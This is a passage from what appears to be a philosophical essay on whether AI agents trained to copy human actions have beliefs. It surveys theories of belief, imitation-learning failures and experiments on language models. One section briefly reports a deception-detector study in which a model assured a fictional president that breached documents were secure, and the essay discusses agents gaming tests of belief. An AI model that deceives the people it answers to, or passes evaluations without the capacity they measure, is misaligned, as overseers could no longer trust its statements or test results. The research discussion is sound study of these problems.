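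Schwitzgebel also argues from what we use the word "believe" for. In his example, Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan shares all her tendencies to act, feel and reason about dungarees but has quite different inner workings. Even if we insisted that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, because that is what we need to know when we buy either of them a birthday present. He suggests that this is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

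Schwitzgebel's own version of the theory counts tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise when the drawer turns out to be empty, as part of the pattern that makes up belief. A perfect copier with no experiences would then be an in-between case. It would have much of what makes a believer but lack the experiences, and behaviour can't settle whether an agent has those. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this asks too much. They argue that if aliens made contact with us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel writes "belief*" for the pattern without any commitment to experience, and predicts that in practice people will forget the asterisk and just call it belief.

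Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett reach a similar result by starting from an observer. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can explain its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Dennett adds that this explanation must be better than one that treats the system as a physical object or an artefact, so a thermometer doesn't qualify just because we could say it believes the room is warm. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies the theory to language models that produce a new name and use it to refer to something. This is easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing its workings, and for an interpretationist that is direct evidence that the model has them.

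For an interpretationist, the same behaviour can be explained both by copying and by belief. A full account of how an agent learned its behaviour from people would not show that it had no beliefs, just as a full account of the neurons behind someone's walk to the fridge would not show that they had no belief about the milk. The two explanations conflict only where they predict different behaviour, for example where copying would lead an agent to keep doing what the people in its examples did even though the facts now call for something else.

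Interpretationism seems to make belief too easy to have, since any behaviour will fit some bizarre set of beliefs and desires. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder accepts this point and concludes that we have to measure an agent against what a rational agent ought to believe in its circumstances. For simple decisions, Wilder and the doctoral student Khurram Yamin can state the standard exactly. If an agent acts on its belief about some hidden fact, once we know the belief, learning the fact should not help us predict the action. Strong language models nearly meet such conditions. Wilder thinks it is useful to describe them as having beliefs in such tasks, but leaves open whether the believer is the model or a character it plays.

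In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists would call this belief, but Chalmers takes no position on whether it is. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, stresses that the notion is a definition and not a theory about what beliefs are. The term lets engineers discuss whether an agent quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without first settling what belief is. Some critics object that language models behave too erratically to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers answers that a consistent core of behaviour is enough to support many of them, even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have any.

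A perfect copier would have quasi-beliefs by definition, so nobody could completely fake a quasi-belief. The same is true of belief on the dispositional and interpretationist theories, apart from any experience that Schwitzgebel would also require. This does not refute the first premise of the gaming argument, which is about any given marker. A marker is a small part of the pattern, and an agent can have it without the rest.

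### Belief as an inner state

Many philosophers would deny that the whole pattern of behaviour is enough for belief. Representationalists, who are probably the majority among philosophers of mind, hold that to have a belief is to have an inner state with a particular content and the right causal powers. A perfect copier might act correctly in every situation without any such state, and then it would have no belief. So for representationalists, the first premise is true even of the whole pattern.

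Jerry Fodor set three conditions for a psychological theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. The states it describes must be capable of being true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. They must cause things. And the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents clearly meet these conditions. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was a language model connected to a file of English sentences. The file began with a description of the character, and the program added what the character observed. The program picked out important sentences and fed them to the model, which wrote a plan for the day. One resident, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's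 Day party, invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. The sentences in the file have meanings and affect what the resident does, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have English as their language of thought.

A calendar program can meet the first two conditions by storing the sentence "party at five" and sounding an alarm because of it, but hardly anyone would say that the calendar believes there is a party at five. It fails the third condition because it won't buy food, warn a guest who is running late, or change the plans when the host falls ill. Whether an agent meets the third condition depends on how it behaves across many situations, so a representationalist who relies on Fodor's conditions still needs much of the evidence that a dispositionalist needs.

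Some theories set stricter requirements for a system's internal states. Psychofunctionalists count a state as a belief only if it plays the role that belief has in a scientific theory of human cognition, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language-model agents may not qualify. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and reach a more cautious conclusion. They think the behaviour of language models in games suggests the rich plans that go with beliefs and desires, but they find the data inconclusive. Neither paper settles which states inside a model, as opposed to sentences in a file outside it, would count as beliefs, though researchers have proposed separate criteria for these internal states.

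### Belief as a state with the right history

According to Fred Dretske, whether an inner state is a belief depends partly on how it came to control action. A state indicates a fact if, under normal conditions, it occurs only when the fact holds, as a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is pressing the button. On Dretske's account, such a state becomes a belief only when learning gives it control over some action because of what it indicates.

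Stich illustrates the account with a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. Some perceptual state in the rat indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no connection with pressing. Presses made while the light is on bring food, and this conditioning connects the state to pressing. The state now has the function of indicating the light, and since it also shapes what the rat does, it is a belief, or at least a primitive version of one. Because the state has this function, it can fail at it, so if a fault in the rat's eye produces the state in the dark, the rat has a false belief about the light.

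Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor. When a rat has been conditioned to press a lever in response to a light, the light triggers the press, and the conditioning explains why it does. Similarly, two AI agents might both leave the payment code alone when they see an old date at the top of a log, but only one might believe that the log is out of date, because training linked the date to that action for a different reason in each agent.

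Suppose a model has an inner state that occurs when a log is out of date, and imitation training connects that state with leaving the code because the programmers in the examples did so. They left because the log was out of date, so that fact helps explain the model's action, but only indirectly. If all those programmers had foolishly trusted old logs, training would have connected the same state with staying, even though old logs would have been just as misleading. The state came to influence the model's actions because it helped predict what programmers do. If it has a function at all, its function seems to be indicating a programmer's next move, and it indicates the log's age only as a means to that.

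That conclusion is a little hasty for agents whose developers select the examples. If the developers keep only the records in which someone fixed the program, they will exclude most of the programmers who trusted old logs. The model then learns to leave partly because leaving works. The results of actions therefore influence which ones the model copies, although it never experienced those results itself.

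Reward training is much closer to the rat's history, since it strengthens leaving the code because leaving it tends to produce a working program. Even if every programmer in the examples had trusted old logs, reward training could still have taught the model to leave the code, provided the model sometimes tried that. But imitation has usually created the connection already, so reward may only strengthen it, whereas the rat's conditioning created it from nothing. Dretske's account could probably allow for this if reward keeps the connection in place, but an agent whose behaviour barely changed under reward training would have a weaker claim to belief.

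The source of the reward also matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether anything in a language model's training gives its inner states the function of tracking the world. They doubt that predicting text is enough by itself, but see more promise in training on human feedback. In this training, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model is adjusted to score well on those predictions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their reasoning, which is that this in effect trains the model to bring its answers into line with how things are. But a false answer that the raters would have liked scores as high as a true one. A repair that merely looks right is less likely to pass a check that runs the repaired program.

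On Dretske's theory, then, a perfect copier that had learned by imitation alone could act flawlessly and still lack the belief. No test of its behaviour would reveal this, though its developers might find out from their training records. The theory also implies that if a perfect duplicate of the trained rat came into existence by chance, it would have no belief about the light, even though it would press the bar whenever the light came on. Schwitzgebel finds that sort of conclusion wrong, and people who agree have a reason to prefer a dispositional theory.

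### The machine that looks up every reply

The best-known objection to dispositional theories is a thought experiment about a machine that seems to have all the right dispositions but no mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. They might choose each reply by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line. It will respond sensibly to anything, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

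Block was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but his machine is just as much a problem for theories of belief. It would answer questions about where Aunt Bertha keeps her tea consistently for the full hour, yet it is hard to accept that a search through a list believes anything about tea. Block also argued that a table of this kind could control a robot, so the objection applies to actions as well as talk.

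Another of Block's examples is even closer to the copying explanation. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He repeats the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, repeats the second's reply against the first, and so on. His games look brilliant, but he is only passing moves between his opponents. Block concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the extent that it echoes someone else's.

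One objection is that the machine is too big to exist. Block's rough estimate assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only needs to be conceivable. If intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, then an unintelligent machine with that capacity should be inconceivable, but we can conceive of this one.

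This is a fair answer to someone offering a definition, but it has less force when we are explaining an actual agent's behaviour. Palminteri and Wu make this point about consciousness in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*. An empirical scientist has to choose among physically possible explanations, and one who gets prompt, sensible replies to nearly any question can rule out the lookup table. Training could not produce the table either. Even if a model with a trillion adjustable values could store a whole conversation in each, it would hold only part of the table, and people have not written enough conversations to fill the rest. An agent that responds well to a vast range of new situations must therefore be doing something other than looking up what someone did.

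Other critics deny that even the imaginary machine shows what Block thought. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a programmer might produce the table automatically from a working computer model of a mind, by transforming the model into a faster program that computes everything in advance. If we would grant mental states to the original, it is unclear why we should deny them to the table. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If either critic is right, the machine is not a counterexample to dispositional theories.

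Block briefly mentions a smaller machine that is a more realistic threat. It would combine a modest number of stored conversations with simple tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. That program fooled people in short conversations but rarely did so when they made a determined effort to explore its limits. A trained agent could resemble this machine, with many memorised cases and some rough rules for extending them to new ones. It might do very well on a researcher's tests, but even a dispositionalist would deny that it had the belief, because it would lack the whole pattern of dispositions.

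### Gaming as a problem of sampling

On dispositional theories, an agent games a test of belief by passing it without having the rest of the pattern of dispositions that makes up the belief. Detecting gaming is therefore a sampling problem, in which researchers must judge whether the few situations they try represent all the situations in which the belief would make a difference. Block observed that passing a test is not conclusive evidence even of a disposition to pass it. According to Schwitzgebel, nobody can list all the dispositions that make up a belief. For example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor, and that tendency is also part of having the belief.

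Researchers would learn a lot from fifty passes if they could draw the fifty situations at random from the full range. An agent that went wrong in 6% of all situations would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). But nobody can list all the situations, so researchers have to think of some themselves. They are likely to think of ones that people have often been in and written about, which are also the ones an agent has learned from.

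An agent might be trained on many examples of programmers setting aside old logs. Researchers then give it fifty faulty programs, each with a misleading log from the previous year. Each time, the agent reads the date and looks elsewhere, so it seems to understand that the logs are out of date. In the fifty-first test, the researchers ask why last year's version crashed. The old log is now the best evidence available, but the agent again reads the date and sets the log aside. An agent that believed the log came from last year, and wanted to explain last year's crash, would have used it. This agent may have learned only to set aside old logs, which was enough for the first fifty tests.

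Some invented figures show how unequal the evidence is. Suppose that an agent with the whole pattern passes 95% of both familiar and unfamiliar tests, while an agent with only the rule passes 95% of familiar tests and 20% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that we start out thinking the two equally likely. The fifty familiar passes have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they leave the probability that the agent has the whole pattern at 0.5. The one unfamiliar failure has a ratio of 0.05 to 0.80, or 1 to 16, and lowers the probability to about 0.06. If the agent had passed that test, the probability would have risen to 0.83.

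A real failure would need more investigation, as failures by rats did. The agent may have misread the question. Believers also act from habit, and someone who knows that a log is a year old may throw it out before remembering why they wanted it. If the agent went on to write in its report that the log dated from last year, and used that fact correctly elsewhere, it would have a good part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel expects many cases like this. In March 2025 he asked the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He did not credit it with a belief* about this, but he thought that models handled better-known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, consistently enough to qualify. He sees the practical difficulty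 as finding where such beliefs* end and unreliable responses begin.

Sampling also matters to representationalists, who need evidence that something inside the agent stands for the age of the log. An agent that follows a rule such as "drop old logs" can succeed in fifty familiar cases without much inside it that stands for the log's age. Success is far harder when situations vary widely in what the agent wants and what it has been told. According to mathematical results that Wilder cites, agents that perform well enough across diverse environments and goals must internally track certain features of how their world works.

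## What copying human actions gives an agent

A woman sees her husband put a key in the third drawer of a desk, and later she opens that drawer to get the key. A model trained on a recording of her learns to open the third drawer too. The model could match her perfectly here without representing the key, or it could keep track of the key as she did. Which is more likely depends on how much the training examples vary and on whether the recording shows what she saw.

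### Where the examples come from

The most direct examples of human action are recordings of people at work. In 2025 the OpenCUA project released recordings of people carrying out more than 22,000 tasks on ordinary computers. The recordings showed clicks and keystrokes but not the reasoning behind them, so the researchers had a language model write reasoning for each step. An agent trained on this material copies both the person's actions and another model's guess at the reasons for them.

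Recordings like these are expensive, and models now produce many of the examples that agents copy. SWE-smith, a 2025 paper that introduced a collection of faulty programs, trained a coding agent on about 5,000 repairs by other models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported the same year that it had trained its Kimi K2 model partly on simulated tasks, in which models played the user and the agent, and another model judged which attempts to keep. The leading American companies publish too little about their data for outsiders to tell how much of it comes from models. Examples written by models still depend heavily on human behaviour, because those models learned from human text.

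Nearly all agents are also first trained on ordinary writing, which shows some markers less often than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages for passages in which the writer checked a result or abandoned a failed approach. Such passages were rare, presumably because people publish the solution and leave out the failed attempts. The opportunity premise of the gaming argument, that training gave the agent what it needed to show a marker without the belief, may therefore be better supported for some markers than for others.

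### Copying the action without the reason

Suppose that every recording of the woman begins after her husband has put the key away. She opens the third drawer in 60% of the recordings, the first in 30% and the second in 10%, and the key is always where she looks. Nothing in a recording reveals in advance which drawer it will be. The best a copier can do is to give the three drawers those same probabilities. In general, it learns an average over the beliefs the demonstrator might have had:

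p(action | history) = Σ p(action | belief, history) × p(belief | history)

Here the history is everything the copier can see up to that point, and the sum runs over the demonstrator's possible beliefs. Imitation training fits the left-hand side. The beliefs appear only on the right-hand side, and the copier can learn the average directly from the actions without working out any of its terms.

The copier now faces the desk, with the key hidden in each drawer as often as before. If it chooses according to the probabilities it has learned, it will go straight to one drawer, as she did. It will find the key 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), whereas she always found it. Anyone who saw one of the successes would see a good marker of belief, although nothing in the copier depended on where the key was.

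*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works out what an agent that copies an expert would predict after it acts. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The copier doesn't know, so it picks a box at random. In every record it learned from, the opened box contained the prize, so it predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. The copier has treated its own random choice as if the expert had made it, and therefore as evidence of where the prize is. The paper calls this a self-delusion.

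Belief normally comes before action. We explain the expert's choice by saying that she believed the prize was in that box. If the copier has any such belief, it has it because it chose the box. If an experimenter asked the copier what was inside just before the lid came up, it would confidently give an answer that fit its action. The experimenter might then count the answer and the action as two separate pieces of evidence that the copier had known where the prize was.

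The copier would avoid the mistake if it treated its own choice as an *intervention*, which is the term in the theory of causation for setting something from outside. Writing do(a) for an action the copier chose itself, the rule is

P(prize's location | do(a)) = P(prize's location)

so choosing a box leaves the probability at one half until the box is open. The copier can learn from what its action brings about, but not from the fact that it acted.

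Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer task with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time. A copier that treated its own earlier choices as if the expert had made them settled on a poor machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs it chose the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it was paid only five times. The copier was mostly responding to its own past choices, though its consistency might look like firm conviction. A copier that treated its choices as interventions settled on the best machine in all three runs.

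More recordings would not solve the problem, because even a collection with every possible sequence of events would leave out what the expert knew. According to Ortega and colleagues, "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Their solution is to have the expert watch the learner's attempts and show, at each step, what she would have done. Recordings alone can't provide this, because they contain only the situations that the expert's choices led to.

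A copier can also go wrong when it has too much information. In the standard example, used in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), a system learns to drive from recordings that show the car's own brake light. The light is on whenever the driver is braking, so a copier can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light doesn't come on until the car brakes, so a copier that relies on it won't start braking. The driver braked because of some hazard, which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found that giving a copier more information can make it perform worse for this reason, both in standard control tasks and in realistic driving.

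A copier that sees only its own recent actions can come to rely on them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes imitators that rely on the previous action, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. One remedy is to record more about the demonstrator, as *GABRIL* (2025) does with data on where the human was looking. This gives the copier a clue to what the human was responding to.

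A coding agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the programmers in its examples usually typed a comment such as "this log is from last year" before they left a log file. Their belief about the log led them both to write the comment and to leave. The agent might learn to leave whenever it sees such a comment, even if the comment is wrong, and to stay in an out-of-date log if nobody has commented on it.

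### When the recording shows what she saw

Now let the recordings start earlier, so that they show the husband putting the key away while his wife watches. Her belief about the key then follows from what the copier can see, and the average reduces to a single term:

p(action | history) = p(action | her belief, history)

To match the person it copies across thousands of recordings, with different desks, rooms and hidden objects, the copier has to open whichever drawer the object went into, so a preference for the third drawer is not enough. Something in the copier has to vary with where the object went and guide which drawer it opens. This is much of what the chimpanzee experiments were meant to show about the apes and the food.

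Ortega and colleagues agree that the delusion disappears when nothing relevant is hidden, and is small when the copier's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Many coding agents are fairly close to this case, because a programmer's evidence is mostly text on a screen, and the agent can receive the same text. But the programmer may also remember a similar fault from last year or have just asked a colleague, and the record may not include either.

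There is also reason to expect an agent that copies behaviour closely to acquire some of the mechanisms behind it. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that over evolutionary time, the most efficient way to act reliably as if you have a long-term memory is to have one. They don't think this applies to most mimics, because a mimic only has to satisfy its receiver, and receivers are easily satisfied. A mimic would need the real feature only if its receiver could detect any difference. Imitation training is more demanding than a parrot's owner, since it scores the model on every step of every example, but it can detect only the differences that affect performance on those examples. If a shortcut such as the brake light works in all of them, training won't penalise it.

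A good copier also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose a recording shows a husband moving a key from the third drawer to the first while his wife is out of the room. When she comes back for the key, she opens the third drawer. The copier will do the same, even though the recording shows where the key is. If it wanted the key and acted on its own belief about where the key was, it would open the first drawer. To copy her correctly, it has to track where she last saw the key, which is more sophisticated than tracking the key itself. Its action is therefore evidence of what she believed, and we can't simply infer the copier's own belief from it.

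Psychologists use stories like this, called false-belief tasks, to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models with public weights 192 such passages, made up of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. In each passage, one character puts an object in one place and another character moves it, either while the first is present or while the first is away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about where the first character thinks the object is or looks for it. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as endings.

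Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who had each read one passage. The models averaged 56.4% overall, where guessing would give 50%. One of the best performers had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so predicting what people write can give a model some ability to track what a character has seen. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The study left out the leading commercial models, so we can't tell from its figures how well today's agents would do.

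Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the object's old location when the sentence said that the character "thinks" it is somewhere than when it said that the character "looks" there. This effect in people fell in the middle of the models' range, whereas the effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any model. The researchers suggest that people often write "thinks" when the thought is doubtful or false, so a model can learn the association from the word alone. Working out what someone has seen probably requires keeping track of the whole situation. If so, two behaviours that seem equally good signs of belief in a person can differ greatly in how easily a model can copy them.

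### Checking learned from wrong answers

Gandhi and colleagues came closest to testing what a model gains from examples of someone changing course. They gave two small models the same reward training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, but Llama-3.2-3B reached only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and to backtrack when an approach wasn't working, while Llama seldom did either.

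The team then had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write worked examples that contained these behaviours, and trained Llama to reproduce them. After the same reward training as before, Llama did as well as Qwen. It did just as well in a further version where every example ended in a wrong answer.

This result gives the copying explanation some support. Llama learned the habit of checking from another model's writing, even though the checking in those examples had failed to produce a right answer. We could therefore explain where Llama's backtracking came from without mentioning any belief about the puzzle it was solving.

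When Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the examples with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama's score stayed at roughly 30–35%. A model that only reproduced phrases such as "let's check that" would have gained little, because checking helps on a new puzzle only if it responds to that puzzle's numbers, and abandoning an approach helps most when the approach is failing. The examples seem to have taught Llama a procedure it could apply to new cases.

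We can't tell how much of this came from copying alone, because the team compared accuracy after reward training, which could have made a rough imitation effective. Worked examples also aren't always necessary. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) reports backtracking and self-correction in a model whose reasoning was trained only with rewards, though the model it started from had already learned from a lot of human text.

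### Trading points against pain

An animal that puts up with more cold to get better food seems to be weighing the cold against the food, and some researchers treat such trade-offs as evidence of pleasure and pain. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) adapted the idea for nine language models. Each model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points. Its goal was to get as many points as possible. In one version, the instructions added that choosing 3 would also cause a moment of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. Other versions described the pain in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", or promised pleasure for choosing 2. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times.

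When the prompt didn't mention pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time. On the numerical scale, six became less likely to choose 3 as the stated pain increased. Four models made at least one clear trade-off, in which most answers switched once the pain or pleasure passed some threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain.

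If a person gave up a point to avoid severe pain, we would infer that they believed choosing 3 would hurt. That inference is weak for the language models because the experiment had no means of causing pain, and people's writing is full of information about how much they will give up to avoid it. The researchers raise the gaming problem and think that trade-offs are weaker evidence of sentience in language models than in animals. They conclude, more modestly, that some language models have a fairly detailed representation of how pleasure and pain motivate people.

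A model that chooses differently when pain is described as "mild" than when it is described as "excruciating" must somehow distinguish the two and connect the difference to its choice. It may have learned a good deal about how pain affects people without believing that anything will hurt. Copying behaviour that indicates a state in humans can therefore give a model real knowledge about that state in others without producing it in the model.

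### Training on the reactions that come from a belief

In the drawer example, the demonstrator's belief changed from one recording to the next. If all the examples come from a single belief, an agent that copies them benefits more from learning what they have in common. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person notices, how they explain events and how they react to them.

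The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday situations from the viewpoint of a person with one of six beliefs: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. It wrote about 340 reactions for each belief, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of them. For each belief, the researchers trained a separate version of every model on that belief's reactions alone. They then presented each version with new situations and asked about matters the training had not covered, such as how to cope with a setback or why something had gone wrong. Each situation came with six possible replies, one written from each belief, and the researchers recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability.

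Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training raised the figure for the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on neutral replies to the same situations did not have this effect. A general shift towards negative or positive replies doesn't fully explain the increase. When a model chose a reply of the same kind as its trained belief, negative or positive, it picked the one for that exact belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised replies for "worthless" even more than replies for "unlovable".

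The training also changed what the models did on an unrelated task. Wu and colleagues gave some of them factual questions with the option of answering "I don't know". No such questions appeared in the training data. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the version trained on "incapable" answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the version trained on "capable". This difference is hard to explain if the models had learned only the wording of the reactions.

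Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, found a similar spread from choices of action to questionnaire answers. They trained two models to read a situation with four possible responses and output only the number of one response. They trained one version of each model to always choose withdrawn or self-blaming responses, and another to always choose suspicious ones. On a depression questionnaire, a Qwen model trained on the withdrawn choices gave the depressed answers an average probability of 0.88, compared with 0.13 for a version trained on healthy choices. On a paranoia questionnaire, the same model gave the paranoid answers an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.92 for the version trained on suspicious choices. Training on random choices produced much smaller and less specific changes.

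The experiment involved more than actions. The model was instructed to pick the maladaptive option, and the options often included the thought behind the action. In one, the person stays away from a party because they would only bring everyone down. A model that learned to choose such options had the belief, or something close to it, stated in its input.

Wu and colleagues' study avoids most of that problem but has another limitation. In one of the models, they subtracted how probable each reply was after a neutral opening, to see how much the choice depended on the situation described. The shift fell from 22 to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a general preference for certain kinds of reply. The team also did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, as the stone test did with the chimpanzees. A model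 that keeps answering "I don't know" after a long run of correct answers might have a stubborn belief, as some depressed people do, or might only have acquired a habit. Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses that behaves as a belief should according to the theory. On a dispositional theory, they found a substantial part of that pattern, but an important part is still untested.

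### Whose belief an action shows

A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Language models can also play characters, so a marker of belief in a model's behaviour may reflect the character's beliefs rather than the model's. Wilder left open whether the model or the character holds the belief, and the answer affects what we can infer from the behaviour.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model's actions reflect its beliefs. In one honesty test, researchers tell a model that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues told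 models in scenarios from this test that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always went back to describing themselves as Gemini. Gemini's answer to the president therefore doesn't establish that it believed the situation was real.

When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. This did not happen when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself. They follow Dennett in judging beliefs by how well they predict behaviour.

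Smith and colleagues think that belief is harder to attribute to language models than to animals, for three reasons. A few words of context can change a model's apparent beliefs. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, but we know much less about what a model wants, if it wants anything, which makes its actions harder to interpret. And in conversation a model only produces text, so researchers can't check whether its actions match its statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be better subjects in this last respect, because what they do can conflict with what they say.

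Agents play a character, usually a competent assistant, but their actions have real effects. If an agent deletes a file, the file is gone whether we attribute the decision to the assistant or to the model behind it. Which of them holds the belief may not matter much for predicting what the agent will do next, unless its role changes. Suppose researchers tell an agent to play a careless programmer who trusts an old log, and it edits the payment code as that programmer would. When they end the role-play and ask it to repair the program properly, it disregards the log because of the date at the top. The character trusted the log, but the model had information about the date that the character ignored. Researchers who saw only the role-play would have learned about the character's beliefs.

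Wu and colleagues found that a trained pattern can persist when a model's assigned role changes. They trained each model with an instruction saying it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they removed that instruction or replaced it with one for a helpful assistant, between 44% and 88% of the shift produced by training remained. The role therefore contributed to the pattern but did not fully account for it.

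The examples also varied in whose reactions they showed. In one set, the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam. For one of the Llama models, the shift was 16.5 points with this set, compared with 22.0 when the sentences were the model's own replies. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed more in their judgements about Sam, and models trained on their own replies changed more in their judgements about themselves. This suggests that the models distinguished somewhat between their own reactions and another person's. The distinction was weak, though, because training on either one's reactions also changed judgements about the other, and about a third person who never appeared in the examples.

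### Nim and the children

The psychologist Herbert Terrace had a similar problem in the 1970s, when his team at Columbia University raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him signs from American Sign Language. Nim produced thousands of combinations of signs, and Terrace at first thought that some of them were sentences. In 1979, after studying videotapes of the sessions, the team reported that roughly two-fifths of Nim's signing repeated all or part of what his teacher had just signed. For young children the proportion was under a fifth, and it fell as they learned to talk. Terrace concluded that Nim's combinations were poor evidence of grammar. Later researchers found that Nim signed spontaneously much more often in relaxed company than in drills, so the teaching was partly to blame for his copying.

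The videotapes undermined Nim's signing as evidence of language, but nobody concluded that he had no beliefs. The tapes didn't affect the evidence from his other behaviour. He looked for food, avoided people he disliked and played tricks, and he hadn't learned any of that by copying a teacher's hands.

In some respects, children copy even more than apes do. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that were pointless. When the box was transparent, so that the pointless steps could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them. We don't take this as a reason to doubt that children have beliefs, so the fact that an AI agent copies believers isn't enough reason to doubt that it has them.

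We discount a child's behaviour when copying best explains it. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention a child who picks up a pretend briefcase and announces that she will be late for work. Nobody infers that she believes she has a job. But children also cry when they are unhappy, demand food and refuse things, and they aren't copying adults when they do. The same distinction can apply within a single skill. Alex, a grey parrot that learned English words, said "four corner paper" when he was shown a square piece of paper. Schwitzgebel and Pober count this as a true signal because the paper helped explain what he said, even though he was using the ability that other parrots use for mimicry.

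A language-model agent can meet the standard that Alex met. If it responds correctly to facts that nobody has written about, and changes its response when the facts change, those facts help explain what it does. But it still lacks the independent record of behaviour that Nim and the children have, because it learned its words, and much of how it searches, checks and gives up, from people. Reward training could begin to fill this gap, because it can strengthen actions that nobody demonstrated.

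## What training for task success changes

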